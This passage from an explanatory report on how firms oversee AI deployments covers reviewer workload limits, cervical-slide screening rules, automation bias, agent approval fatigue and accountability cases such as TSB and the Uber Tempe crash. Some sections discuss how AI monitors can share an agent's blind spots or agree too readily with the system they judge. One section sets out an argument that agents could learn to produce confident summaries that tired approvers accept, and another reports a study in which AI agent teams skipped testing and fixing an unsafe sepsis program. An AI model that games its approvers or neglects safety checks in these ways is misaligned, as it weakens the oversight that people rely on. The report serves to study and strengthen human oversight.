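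The command should also be able to halt a group of deployments, such as all those that use one model or data source, so that a fault in one group does not force the firm to stop the rest. It should keep working when other systems fail, so it needs separate hosting. If it ran on the same cloud service as the agents, an outage could leave staff unable to reach either. It also needs strict access controls, because an attacker who gained control of it could halt every deployment. At least two people on every shift should be able to use it.

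## Limiting how many decisions one person approves

Approving decisions from a single deployment can take up a person's whole day, so approvals need their own limit, set in items per day rather than deployments. An item is anything the person signs off, such as an insurance claim, a payment or an agent's request to delete a file.

The limit depends on how many hours the reviewer has for reviewing and how many minutes a proper review takes:

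items per day = review hours × 60 ÷ minutes per item

A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs six minutes for each item can approve 60 a day. An auditor can also use a log to check whether a reviewer had enough time. Someone who approves 100 items an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, which is not enough if the file takes two minutes to read. The claims approver receives 300 decisions a day and has five hours for them. At two minutes each, she can properly review 150, so her employer has to find a second reviewer or send her fewer decisions.

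If she approves items from several deployments, the firm should set one limit for her across all of them. Separate limits could each look reasonable and still add up to twice the work she can do. For example, 100 claims at two minutes each and 20 supplier payments at five minutes each fill her five hours.

### The American limit on cervical smears

For decades, US law has limited how many slides a cytotechnologist may examine. Cytotechnologists examine cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal, so the work is much like approving the output of a fairly reliable AI system, with long runs of acceptable items and an occasional dangerous one.

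eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (2026) limits one person to examining 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than an eight-hour workday. An eight-hour day allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. Laboratories may not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on the accuracy of their past work, and reassess it at least every six months.

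The limit followed a November 1987 Wall Street Journal report on cut-rate "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, describes screeners whose employers paid them by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. *Evolution of Pathological Techniques for the Screening of Cervical Cancer* attributes the law to public outrage over workloads that often led to missed abnormalities.

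California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* (1988), it applied only to the slides a laboratory asked someone to read, not to those the person volunteered to read. Many laboratories paid by the slide, so people volunteered. The head of the state's cytotechnologists' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. The federal rule covers second jobs by counting every slide a person examines in 24 hours, across all laboratories.

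The number itself has a weaker basis. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that regulators had chosen the original figures "without any scientific backing". PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists lower limits in other countries, with 80 slides a day in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK. New York State allows 80 gynaecological slides, or up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener, but the state Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appears to propose raising the limit to 100.

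Moriarty still considers workload limits one of the main reasons that the quality of screening has risen since 1988. This is an expert's opinion, not a measured effect, and the same law introduced other checks, including a second review of 10% of the slides that screeners call negative. But even a limit set somewhat too high or too low can stop someone from reading 250 slides a day.

Enforcement has been patchy. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that supervisors set the limit at the maximum for 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists, which suggests that few supervisors adjust it to the person. He had never known a laboratory to notice by itself that a screener had exceeded the limit. Someone had to compare slides with hours on a calculator. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the person read that day. A firm that uses AI can enforce its limit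 more reliably, because its software can count approvals as they happen and stop sending items once the reviewer reaches the limit. The rescreening penalty is also worth copying, because it makes rushing more expensive than hiring another reviewer.

#### How slides screened with computer help count

Since 2003, American laboratories have had devices that scan a slide and pick out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener looks at these areas, called fields of view, and examines the whole slide only if something looks wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device with a limit of 200 slides a day and a later one with a limit of 170. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both a field-of-view review and a full review.

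The FDA settled this in 2010. Under FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if she examines all of it without the device, and as one and a half if she does both. The total may not exceed 100. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener reads 115 slides but uses up only 95 of her allowance:

| Type of review | Slides | Each counts as | Total |
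|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slide, without the device | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| All | 115 | | 95 |

Weighting items by effort is a good idea for AI approvals too, but the weights can give reviewers a reason not to look further. A screener near her limit can read three slides by their selected fields for the same allowance as one slide that she examines in full. An approver has a stronger reason not to look further if a glance and an investigation get the same credit.

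#### Why the professional society recommended fewer

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, using the FDA's counting method, and that nobody screen for more than seven hours a day. The task force considered the official limits extremely high and thought they might make screeners miss significantly more abnormalities, according to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists.

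Elsheikh (2012), the task force's chair, reported in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that the manufacturers' trials behind the limits of 170 and 200 had mostly measured short days. One screener worked an average of 4.2 hours a day, and the manufacturer extrapolated her pace to 230 slides in eight hours. Nobody in the trials had kept up the highest rates for a full day, and the extrapolation did not account for breaks or tiredness.

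The trials also left out paperwork. A screener who examines 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds for each. Handling the slide and using the laboratory's computer take about 91 seconds. That leaves about 53 seconds to examine 22 fields, or about 2.4 seconds per field. A firm that times approvals should likewise subtract the time its reviewers spend opening files and filling in forms.

Two small studies then tested what happens when the same people speed up. In the first, three cytotechnologists raised their average from 87 slides a day to 118 over eight weeks. The share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Among the slides they called borderline, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. This suggests they had begun to miss the less obvious abnormalities. In the second, three people using a different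 device went from 77 slides a day to 114, and the share they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. They also examined the whole slide half as often.

Six people is a small sample, and they might have adapted to the faster pace with more time. However, each study compared people with themselves, so differences in skill can't explain the drop. Both studies counted every slide as one, while the recommended 70 uses the FDA's weights. A screener who reads 100 slides and examines 20 of them in full has an FDA count of 70, so the recommendation roughly matches the pace at which detection began to decline.

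Hologic's instructions for a newer device, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), count each AI-assisted review as half a slide, which again allows 200 a day. In Hologic's trial, screeners detected 81.5% of cases with high-grade changes or cancer when using the AI, compared with 74.0% when reading the slides by microscope alone, but they also raised more false alarms with the AI. The 12 screeners' typical review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster screeners were no less accurate.

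This is good evidence that the AI helps, but weaker evidence for 200 slides a day. Hologic compared naturally fast people with slow ones, so its data don't show what happens when a slow person has to hurry. More than a third of the slides in the trial were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and people find abnormalities more easily when they are common.

### Signatures without reading

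Without an enforced limit, one person can approve more documents than anyone could read. After the American housing crash, lenders needed sworn statements to foreclose on homes. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. In a 160-hour month, that is less than a minute for each. He had sworn to personal knowledge of each case, but he testified that he had not read the statements in full or signed them in front of a notary, a practice the press called robo-signing.

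GMAC called the problem a procedural defect and maintained that the facts in the statements were accurate. Many may have been, but a court relies on such a statement because someone has checked it. In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states. In February 2012 it and four other large mortgage companies reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. The settlement barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged undue haste, an incentive that had also undermined California's slide limit.

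A more recent example is PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna uses to compare the tests and treatments on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. According to a ProPublica article, a copy of which is in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the system let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at the average speed and 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work, at two minutes each.

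Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* called PxDx a simple tool that the press had "grossly mischaracterized". A computer can check whether a diagnosis code matches a list without a doctor's help, but then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and a patient who reads it would reasonably think it did.

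Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that it had wrongly delegated to PxDx its duty to evaluate each claim, as Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports. The judge later sided with Cigna on part of the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, but the rest continued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent other customers by 29 October. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and neither court appears to have made a final ruling on whether the process was lawful.

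### Why review gets worse with volume

Even a reviewer with enough time for every item may catch fewer errors than calculations of review time suggest. The main reasons are that people rely on the system's answer, lose focus over time, and overlook things that rarely occur.

The first is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience therefore reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

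Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove the bias either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed such training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice on half the cases scored 73% on average, while those who received only sound advice scored 85%. The trial shows that many doctors in the first group failed to notice bad advice. It does not show that they would have done better without AI, because part of the gap comes from good advice raising the second group's scores.

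Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during long, monotonous watching. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second.

This decline does not always occur in real work. In a trial in England's breast screening programme (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016), two readers examined the mammograms of each of about 1.2 million women. For half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order from the first, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same women. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers they found, and detection did not fall as a batch went on. The batches usually contained about 35 women, and the readers were trained specialists. Short batches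 are therefore a sensible precaution for AI approvals, but reviewers do not necessarily become ineffective after half an hour.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, and this effect may be the most troublesome for AI oversight. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one in 10 did, they missed 16%, and when one in 100 did, 30%. In a later experiment, cytologists also missed a larger share of abnormalities when these were rare.

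Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and that Wolfe's miss rates apply. In 10,000 decisions, a reviewer would have missed 160 of 1,000 errors before the improvement and would miss 30 of 100 after it. Fewer errors get through, but she catches 70 instead of 840 in the same number of hours. At some point, she would do more good by spending those hours on other work.

### Approving what AI agents ask to do

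Many AI agents create a new kind of approval queue by asking permission before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. This doesn't prove that the users are careless, since at least 93% of the requests may have been harmless. Testing whether they are careless would require measuring how many harmful requests they refuse, for example by planting requests with known errors.

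Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that many users stop approving each step. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which may well be a better use of their attention. But Anthropic benefits when people let its agents run freely, and more frequent interruptions do not show that users step in at the right moments.

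Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026). They argue that the design of current agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent keeps interrupting its user with requests phrased in its own terms, the user stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work and slowly loses the skill to judge it.

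They add that a tired person's approvals could help make the next version of an agent harder to oversee. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept.

They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a real system. Much of their evidence about fading skills comes from early studies and users' own accounts. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The first argument is more convincing. Experienced coders do seem to be adapting, but partly by approving less.

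Several of their remedies would change the daily limit. A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, which counters automation bias but takes longer. A firm could assign approvals to someone who does not benefit from quick approval. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. The firm must then count the items in the batch rather than the clicks, because one click can approve 50 payments.

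### Approving everything, a sample or only the serious decisions

When a queue exceeds the limit, a firm can hire more reviewers or have people approve fewer decisions. If it does the latter, it must decide which decisions go ahead without human approval. The example of the claims system with 300 decisions a day shows what each way of choosing them would miss.

Approving every decision takes ten hours a day, or two reviewers. Only this option gives a human the chance to stop each error before it takes effect, and the law may require it for decisions that must have real human involvement. But a reviewer who has just seen 200 correct items may overlook an error in the next one. The staff who run the system may also become less careful if they assume the approver will catch any errors they let through.

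Reviewing a random 10% takes one hour. A sample is good at finding widespread faults. If an update makes 10% of decisions wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them on the first day. But if a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the chance is only 3% a day. The reviewer would need about a month to find it, and by then it would have affected about ten people. Even when she finds an error, similar errors have usually already taken effect.

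Rechecking only a sample of cervical smears can leave most errors uncorrected. In 1988 the president of a Californian laboratory told the Los Angeles Times that the laboratory rechecked 10% of the slides it had read as normal and found that 5% to 6% of these had been misread. If the error rate was similar among the other slides, about nine out of ten misread slides were reported without correction. Today's US federal rule improves on a purely random sample by requiring the 10% to include patients with a higher risk of cancer. The laboratory must also finish the check before it reports the results. A person reviewing an AI's decisions could likewise add extra items from new suppliers or unusual claims to her sample, and hold them until she has checked them.

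The third choice is to require approval only for decisions that are irreversible or could do serious harm. The reviewer then spends her time where it matters most. Errors are probably more common among difficult cases, so she should also be better at spotting them. Such decisions can be a small share of the total. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible.

Requiring approval only for large or irreversible decisions misses small errors that add up. An invoice agent that overpays 200 suppliers by £40 each loses £8,000, even though no single payment is large enough to need approval. Someone must also sort the decisions correctly, which is hard when a reversible decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, later becomes permanent. Zhu and Cai point out that one short instruction from an agent can affect a live bank or hospital, so the size of an action is also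 a poor guide to whether it needs approval. The firm should therefore decide in advance which kinds of action need approval, and should not let the agent classify its own.

For most deployments, it seems best to approve the serious decisions and sample the rest. Suppose 40 of the 300 claims are refusals, which hurt the customer most, and each takes six minutes to review properly. Reviewing them takes four hours, which leaves the fifth hour to check 30 of the other 260 claims at two minutes each. If 60 refusals arrive one day, the reviewer is two hours short. The software should hold the last 20 for the next morning or send them to a colleague, because if she tries to review all 60 that day, she will have only four minutes for each.

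## Delegating the work while one person stays answerable

When the reviewer sends her last 20 refusals to a colleague, she delegates the work, but the owner of the claims system still answers for the result, as an American laboratory director or securities principal does after delegating. An owner can therefore have many more deployments than she could oversee alone, provided she keeps doing the parts of the job that she can't delegate.

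### What other people can take over

An overseer with a few deployments can take over most of the standing duties. The chief operating officer must still choose the overseers, decide how many deployments each can handle, and make the biggest decisions herself, such as whether to launch a system or give it new powers. She also has to read some of the logs and complaints directly, because a monthly summary would show her only what the overseer noticed and chose to report.

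Specialist reviewers can supply knowledge that the chief operating officer lacks. An employment lawyer could check the applicant-ranking tool for discrimination every quarter, and a security engineer could test whether anyone can trick the invoice agent into paying the wrong account. But each looks at one kind of problem. If the lawyer assumes the data team checks how the rankings affect interview bookings, and the data team assumes the lawyer does, nobody checks. The chief operating officer has to make sure somebody covers the whole system and decide what to do when specialists disagree.

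An on-call rota can cover nights and weekends only if calls are rare. Nobody could handle a daytime overseer's six escalations an hour while on call overnight, so most deployments need a safe default that lasts until morning. The person on call also needs less knowledge than a daytime overseer, because they can usually halt a system and leave the repair to someone who knows it well. The chief operating officer must decide which alerts justify waking someone, what that person may do alone, and who makes the larger decisions at night, which will sometimes have to be her.

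### A structure for 40 deployments

The chief operating officer has ten hours a week for oversight and could handle only four deployments alone. The standing duties for all 40 take 34 hours a week. If the 16 high-harm and medium-harm deployments also each produce a five-minute escalation every two hours, and the low-harm ones produce almost none, that adds 280 escalations, or about 23 hours. The total is then 57 hours a week. An overseer who works 35 hours at 70% utilisation has 24.5 hours for this work, so three could do it.

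Four overseers would be safer than three. Whenever one of three was away, the other two would each have almost 29 hours of work, well over the ceiling. Four would also cope better with a faulty update that made all 16 urgent deployments escalate together. Each would have four cases and start the last one after 15 minutes, whereas with three overseers, one would have six cases and start the last after 25 minutes.

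| Work | Deployments for each overseer | Hours a week for each overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing duties, high harm | 1 | 4 |
| Standing duties, medium harm | 3 | 3 |
| Standing duties, low harm | 6 | 1.5 |
| Escalations from the high-harm and medium-harm deployments | the same 4 | 5.8 |
| Total | 10 | 14.3 |

The firm should give each overseer three limits: ten deployments, four urgent deployments and 24.5 hours a week. An overseer who reaches any of these limits takes on no more deployments until one is removed.

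Each deployment also needs a named deputy to cover when its overseer is away. One colleague could not cover all ten of an absent overseer's deployments, because she would then have nearly 29 hours of work. If two colleagues take five each, the busier one has about 23 hours, which is within the ceiling. But every overseer then has to know 20 deployments, ten of her own and ten as a deputy. Each deputy would also have six urgent deployments instead of four while covering, so the firm might pause two of them during planned leave or bring in extra help.

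The handover rules could be:

- An overseer going off duty writes down open cases, recent changes and anything odd, and stays in charge until the next person confirms.
- If the overseer does not acknowledge an urgent alert within five minutes, the software sends it to the deputy.
- Deputies keep the same access as the overseer at all times, so that nobody has to request it during an incident.
- If neither person answers, the deployment switches to its safe default.
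- When an overseer leaves, the chief operating officer assigns a permanent replacement within a month.
- A second executive can halt any of the 40 deployments when the chief operating officer is away, and the firm records when that person takes over.

The chief operating officer has seven hours a week at 70% utilisation, and she could use them like this:

| What she does herself | How often | Hours a week on average |
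|---|---|---|
| Examine each of the 4 high-harm deployments | 3.5 hours every quarter | 1.1 |
| Examine each of the 12 medium-harm deployments | 1.5 hours twice a year | 0.7 |
| Examine each of the 24 low-harm deployments | 30 minutes once a year | 0.2 |
| Meet each of the 4 overseers | 30 minutes a week | 2 |
| Decide on launches, major changes and staffing | As they arise | 2 |
| Total | | 6 |

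On these invented but plausible figures, delegation raises the number of deployments she can credibly answer for from four to 40, but not much further. A fifth overseer with ten similar deployments would add an hour and a half to her week and take her over seven hours. She could save time on meetings by putting a manager between herself and the overseers, but she would know less about the systems. Beyond this point, it is probably better to make another executive the owner of some deployments.

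### Automated screening

Software screening can save more hours than any of these arrangements. A program, often another AI model, scores each case and passes only the high-scoring ones to a person. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

The customer-service agent with 500 copies refers 1,000 cases a day, which take people about 83 hours. Suppose that 20 of them are serious, and that the screening works as follows:

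| Cases passed to people each day | Staff time | Serious cases people see | Serious cases they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no screening) | 83 hours | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 17 hours | 19 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 hours | 18 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 hours | 15 | 5 |

Going from 50 cases to 100 takes about four more hours a day and catches three more serious cases. Going from 100 to 200 takes another eight hours and catches only one more. The accountable person should decide where to stop, because she answers for the misses. If she keeps the supplier's default setting, she is choosing a stopping point without knowing what it is.

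She also has to find out how many serious cases the screening misses, because they do not appear in anyone's queue. The usual method is to have a person read a random sample of the cases the software held back. When the software passes on 100 cases, the other 900 contain two serious ones. Reading 45 of the 900 takes nearly four hours a day and turns up a miss about once every ten working days, so it could be months before she noticed that the rate had doubled. A fixed rule is safer for the worst kinds of error, such as one under which every complaint that mentions an injury goes to a person whatever its score.

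People who see only the cases that software selects may also forget what an ordinary case looks like. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which maintains their skills but uses up some of the time saved.

#### When the monitor shares the system's errors

An AI monitor may be least reliable at catching the mistakes that matter most. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model, training or instructions can share blind spots, so one may accept another's error, and their agreement is weak evidence that the work is correct. They add that an AI evaluator can be too ready to agree with the system it is judging.

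Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and a monitor catches 90 of them. If a second monitor catches 90% of the rest, only one error gets through. But if eight of the ten missed errors come from a wrong interpretation that the agent and both monitors share, such as of a clause in the refund policy, the second monitor misses those eight as well. A third built on the same model would probably miss them too. A monitor from a different supplier should share fewer errors, although the two models may have been trained on much of the same data. A rule that sends every change of bank details to a person does not depend on any model's judgement.

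*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents in a team keep one another safe. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

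With three of the five models, teams of agents built programs that caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the programs single agents built, a gap of 35 to 59 percentage points. With the other two models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and the same behaviours explained less of it.

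Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Results were better when the project manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and best when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team. The safety lead was an AI agent, so the study is not evidence about whether naming a human would work as well. But it supports the general point that when a team divides up work, somebody needs both responsibility for the whole and the power to fix it.

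The study has limits. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team tested only Anthropic's Claude models. The team also used a Claude model to read the transcripts and record which agents had tested or fixed the program. That model had to quote evidence each time, but it could still miss the same things the agents miss.

A firm may well want an AI as its safety lead, but it cannot make the AI accountable because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the safety lead misses something, the chief operating officer answers for it.

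### What "reasonable steps" meant at TSB

In the case of Carlos Abarca, a British regulator addressed how far an accountable person may rely on what others say. Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. He was a senior manager under the British regime, and his responsibilities included moving the bank onto a new computer platform. SABIS, an IT business in the same corporate group, was to build and run the platform with help from 85 suppliers of its own.

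TSB made the move over a weekend in April 2018, and its online, telephone and branch services began to fail almost immediately. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them all.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how Abarca relied on a letter that SABIS sent him about two weeks before the move, saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and most of the confirmations from SABIS's critical suppliers had similar caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those confirmations critically or ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter.

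The regulator, which is part of the Bank of England, found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. He did not have the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job, even after several services had moved to the new platform and run into trouble. The regulator set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

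Delegation was no defence for Abarca, because TSB's own list of responsibilities made its executives accountable for their part of the move "even where delegation has been made". But the regulator would have accepted checks by his staff, since it faulted him for not ensuring that he "or his CIO team" got enough assurance.

If the supplier of the applicant-ranking tool writes that its new version is fair, the chief operating officer should therefore have someone check which tests are complete and review the results. She should ask again once the remaining tests are finished. If earlier versions had faults, she should also reconsider whether the supplier is competent. Relying on a supplier's assurance would be an easy mistake to repeat with AI, because suppliers usually know far more about their models than customers do. However, a firm should not read too much into one case about a bank's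 computers, especially since Abarca settled and no tribunal tested the regulator's reasoning.

### The driver and the company in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez had much less power than Abarca, a senior executive with a department to help him. On 18 March 2018 she was behind the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, while the car drove itself. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

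Federal investigators found much to fault on both sides. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

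But Uber had made the car depend on its safety driver. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the carmaker's emergency braking was off whenever the car drove itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

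Uber also did little to check that its drivers were watching the road. It had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers in Tempe, or about one for every 16. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had reason to look, since it had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

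The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It also noted that people are very bad at watching automation for failures.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. In March 2019, more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The prosecutor thought that police should investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019), and prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, and Arizona suspended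 its testing.

### Whether naming a person is fair or useful

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. The human is often the last person who could have acted, so the failure looks like theirs, even if other people designed the system, chose the staffing and decided what the human could see.

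Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where misleading instruments confused the operators who took much of the blame. Another is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly by hand. Office workers can be in a similar position. Donna Wilczek of Basware told ITPro that employees with a long queue and little explanation will just click through, and then take the blame for a decision the system had in effect already made.

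On this view, naming the chief operating officer as the owner of 40 deployments could be worse than naming nobody. It would give the firm someone to blame without making any of the systems safer, and the directors who approved the arrangement could say the systems had an owner.

The argument for naming individuals is that when responsibility is shared, often nobody acts. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. A register that lists "the AI committee" as the owner of the ranking tool may have the same effect. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that an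 AI workflow "shouldn't be running" if nobody's name is on it.

The Tempe crash supports both arguments. The person with the least control over the system got the criminal conviction, as Elish's theory predicts. But Uber's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager at the time. Its head of operations did that job on top of his own and had no experience in safety management. A qualified senior safety manager might well have questioned the move to one driver or insisted that supervisors watch the recordings. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department under an experienced head, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away.

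Elish's argument is weaker where the human had control. Vasquez could have watched the road, and it seems fair to hold her answerable for not doing so, but it would not be fair to do the same for the braking software or the empty seat beside her, because other people made those decisions. Abarca is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he had the authority and the staff to ask more questions. His fine also didn't protect the bank. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, according to the Bank of England.

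Naming an accountable person does not guarantee that they will pay attention. Vasquez was inattentive even though she knew that no one else was watching the road. The seizure experiment measured whether people respond within minutes to an obvious emergency, but an executive overseeing 40 systems that show no obvious signs of trouble may feel entirely responsible and still not have time to find out that anything is wrong.

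Both sides can accept naming an accountable person only if she has the power to refuse the assignment, as well as the time, information and authority that credible oversight requires. The power to refuse matters because she is usually the first to know when she no longer has enough time or information. It also makes blame fairer, since she has less excuse if she had what she needed and could have said no.

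Suppose the firm wants to give the chief operating officer ten more deployments and a fifth overseer. Her own duties would then take seven and a half hours a week. At 70% utilisation, she would need to set aside about 10.7 hours for oversight instead of ten, so she could accept on condition that the firm frees up another 45 minutes a week. If it will not, she refuses, and the ten deployments wait until somebody else agrees to own them. If the chief executive launches them anyway, the register should list the chief executive as their owner.

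Overseers need the same right to refuse a deployment. If the chief operating officer can give one of them a fifth urgent deployment over their objection, she has only passed the problem to someone with less power. People may also be afraid to refuse a manager who badly wants a launch, so refusals should go to someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as the head of risk.

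## Testing whether the named person is really overseeing

An owner who has enough time and authority when accepting 40 deployments may stop examining them a year later. The register will not show the change, and records of completed reviews do not prove that the owner is still examining the deployments. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

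Auditors, regulators and board members can use the five tests below. They are ordered from cheapest to most expensive, because an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the named overseer has left the firm, testers don't need to plant errors to see whether she catches them. The testers should not report to the person they are testing.

### Search the register

Auditors first sort the register by owner and look at anyone who has more deployments than the firm's normal number. They then compare the names with staff records to find people who have left, are on long leave or hold another full-time job. The chief operating officer has another full-time job, which is not a failure in itself, but auditors should ask which hours she has set aside for oversight.

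Suppose three medium-harm deployments still list an overseer who left 24 weeks ago. If each needs an hour of oversight a week, the firm has probably missed 72 hours of reviewing logs, handling complaints and re-testing, even though every entry in the register has a name.

Auditors should also compare the register with suppliers' invoices and the firm's access system to find missing deployments. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting ID that links it to a named owner. Shared accounts break that link, so auditors should report them as a fault.

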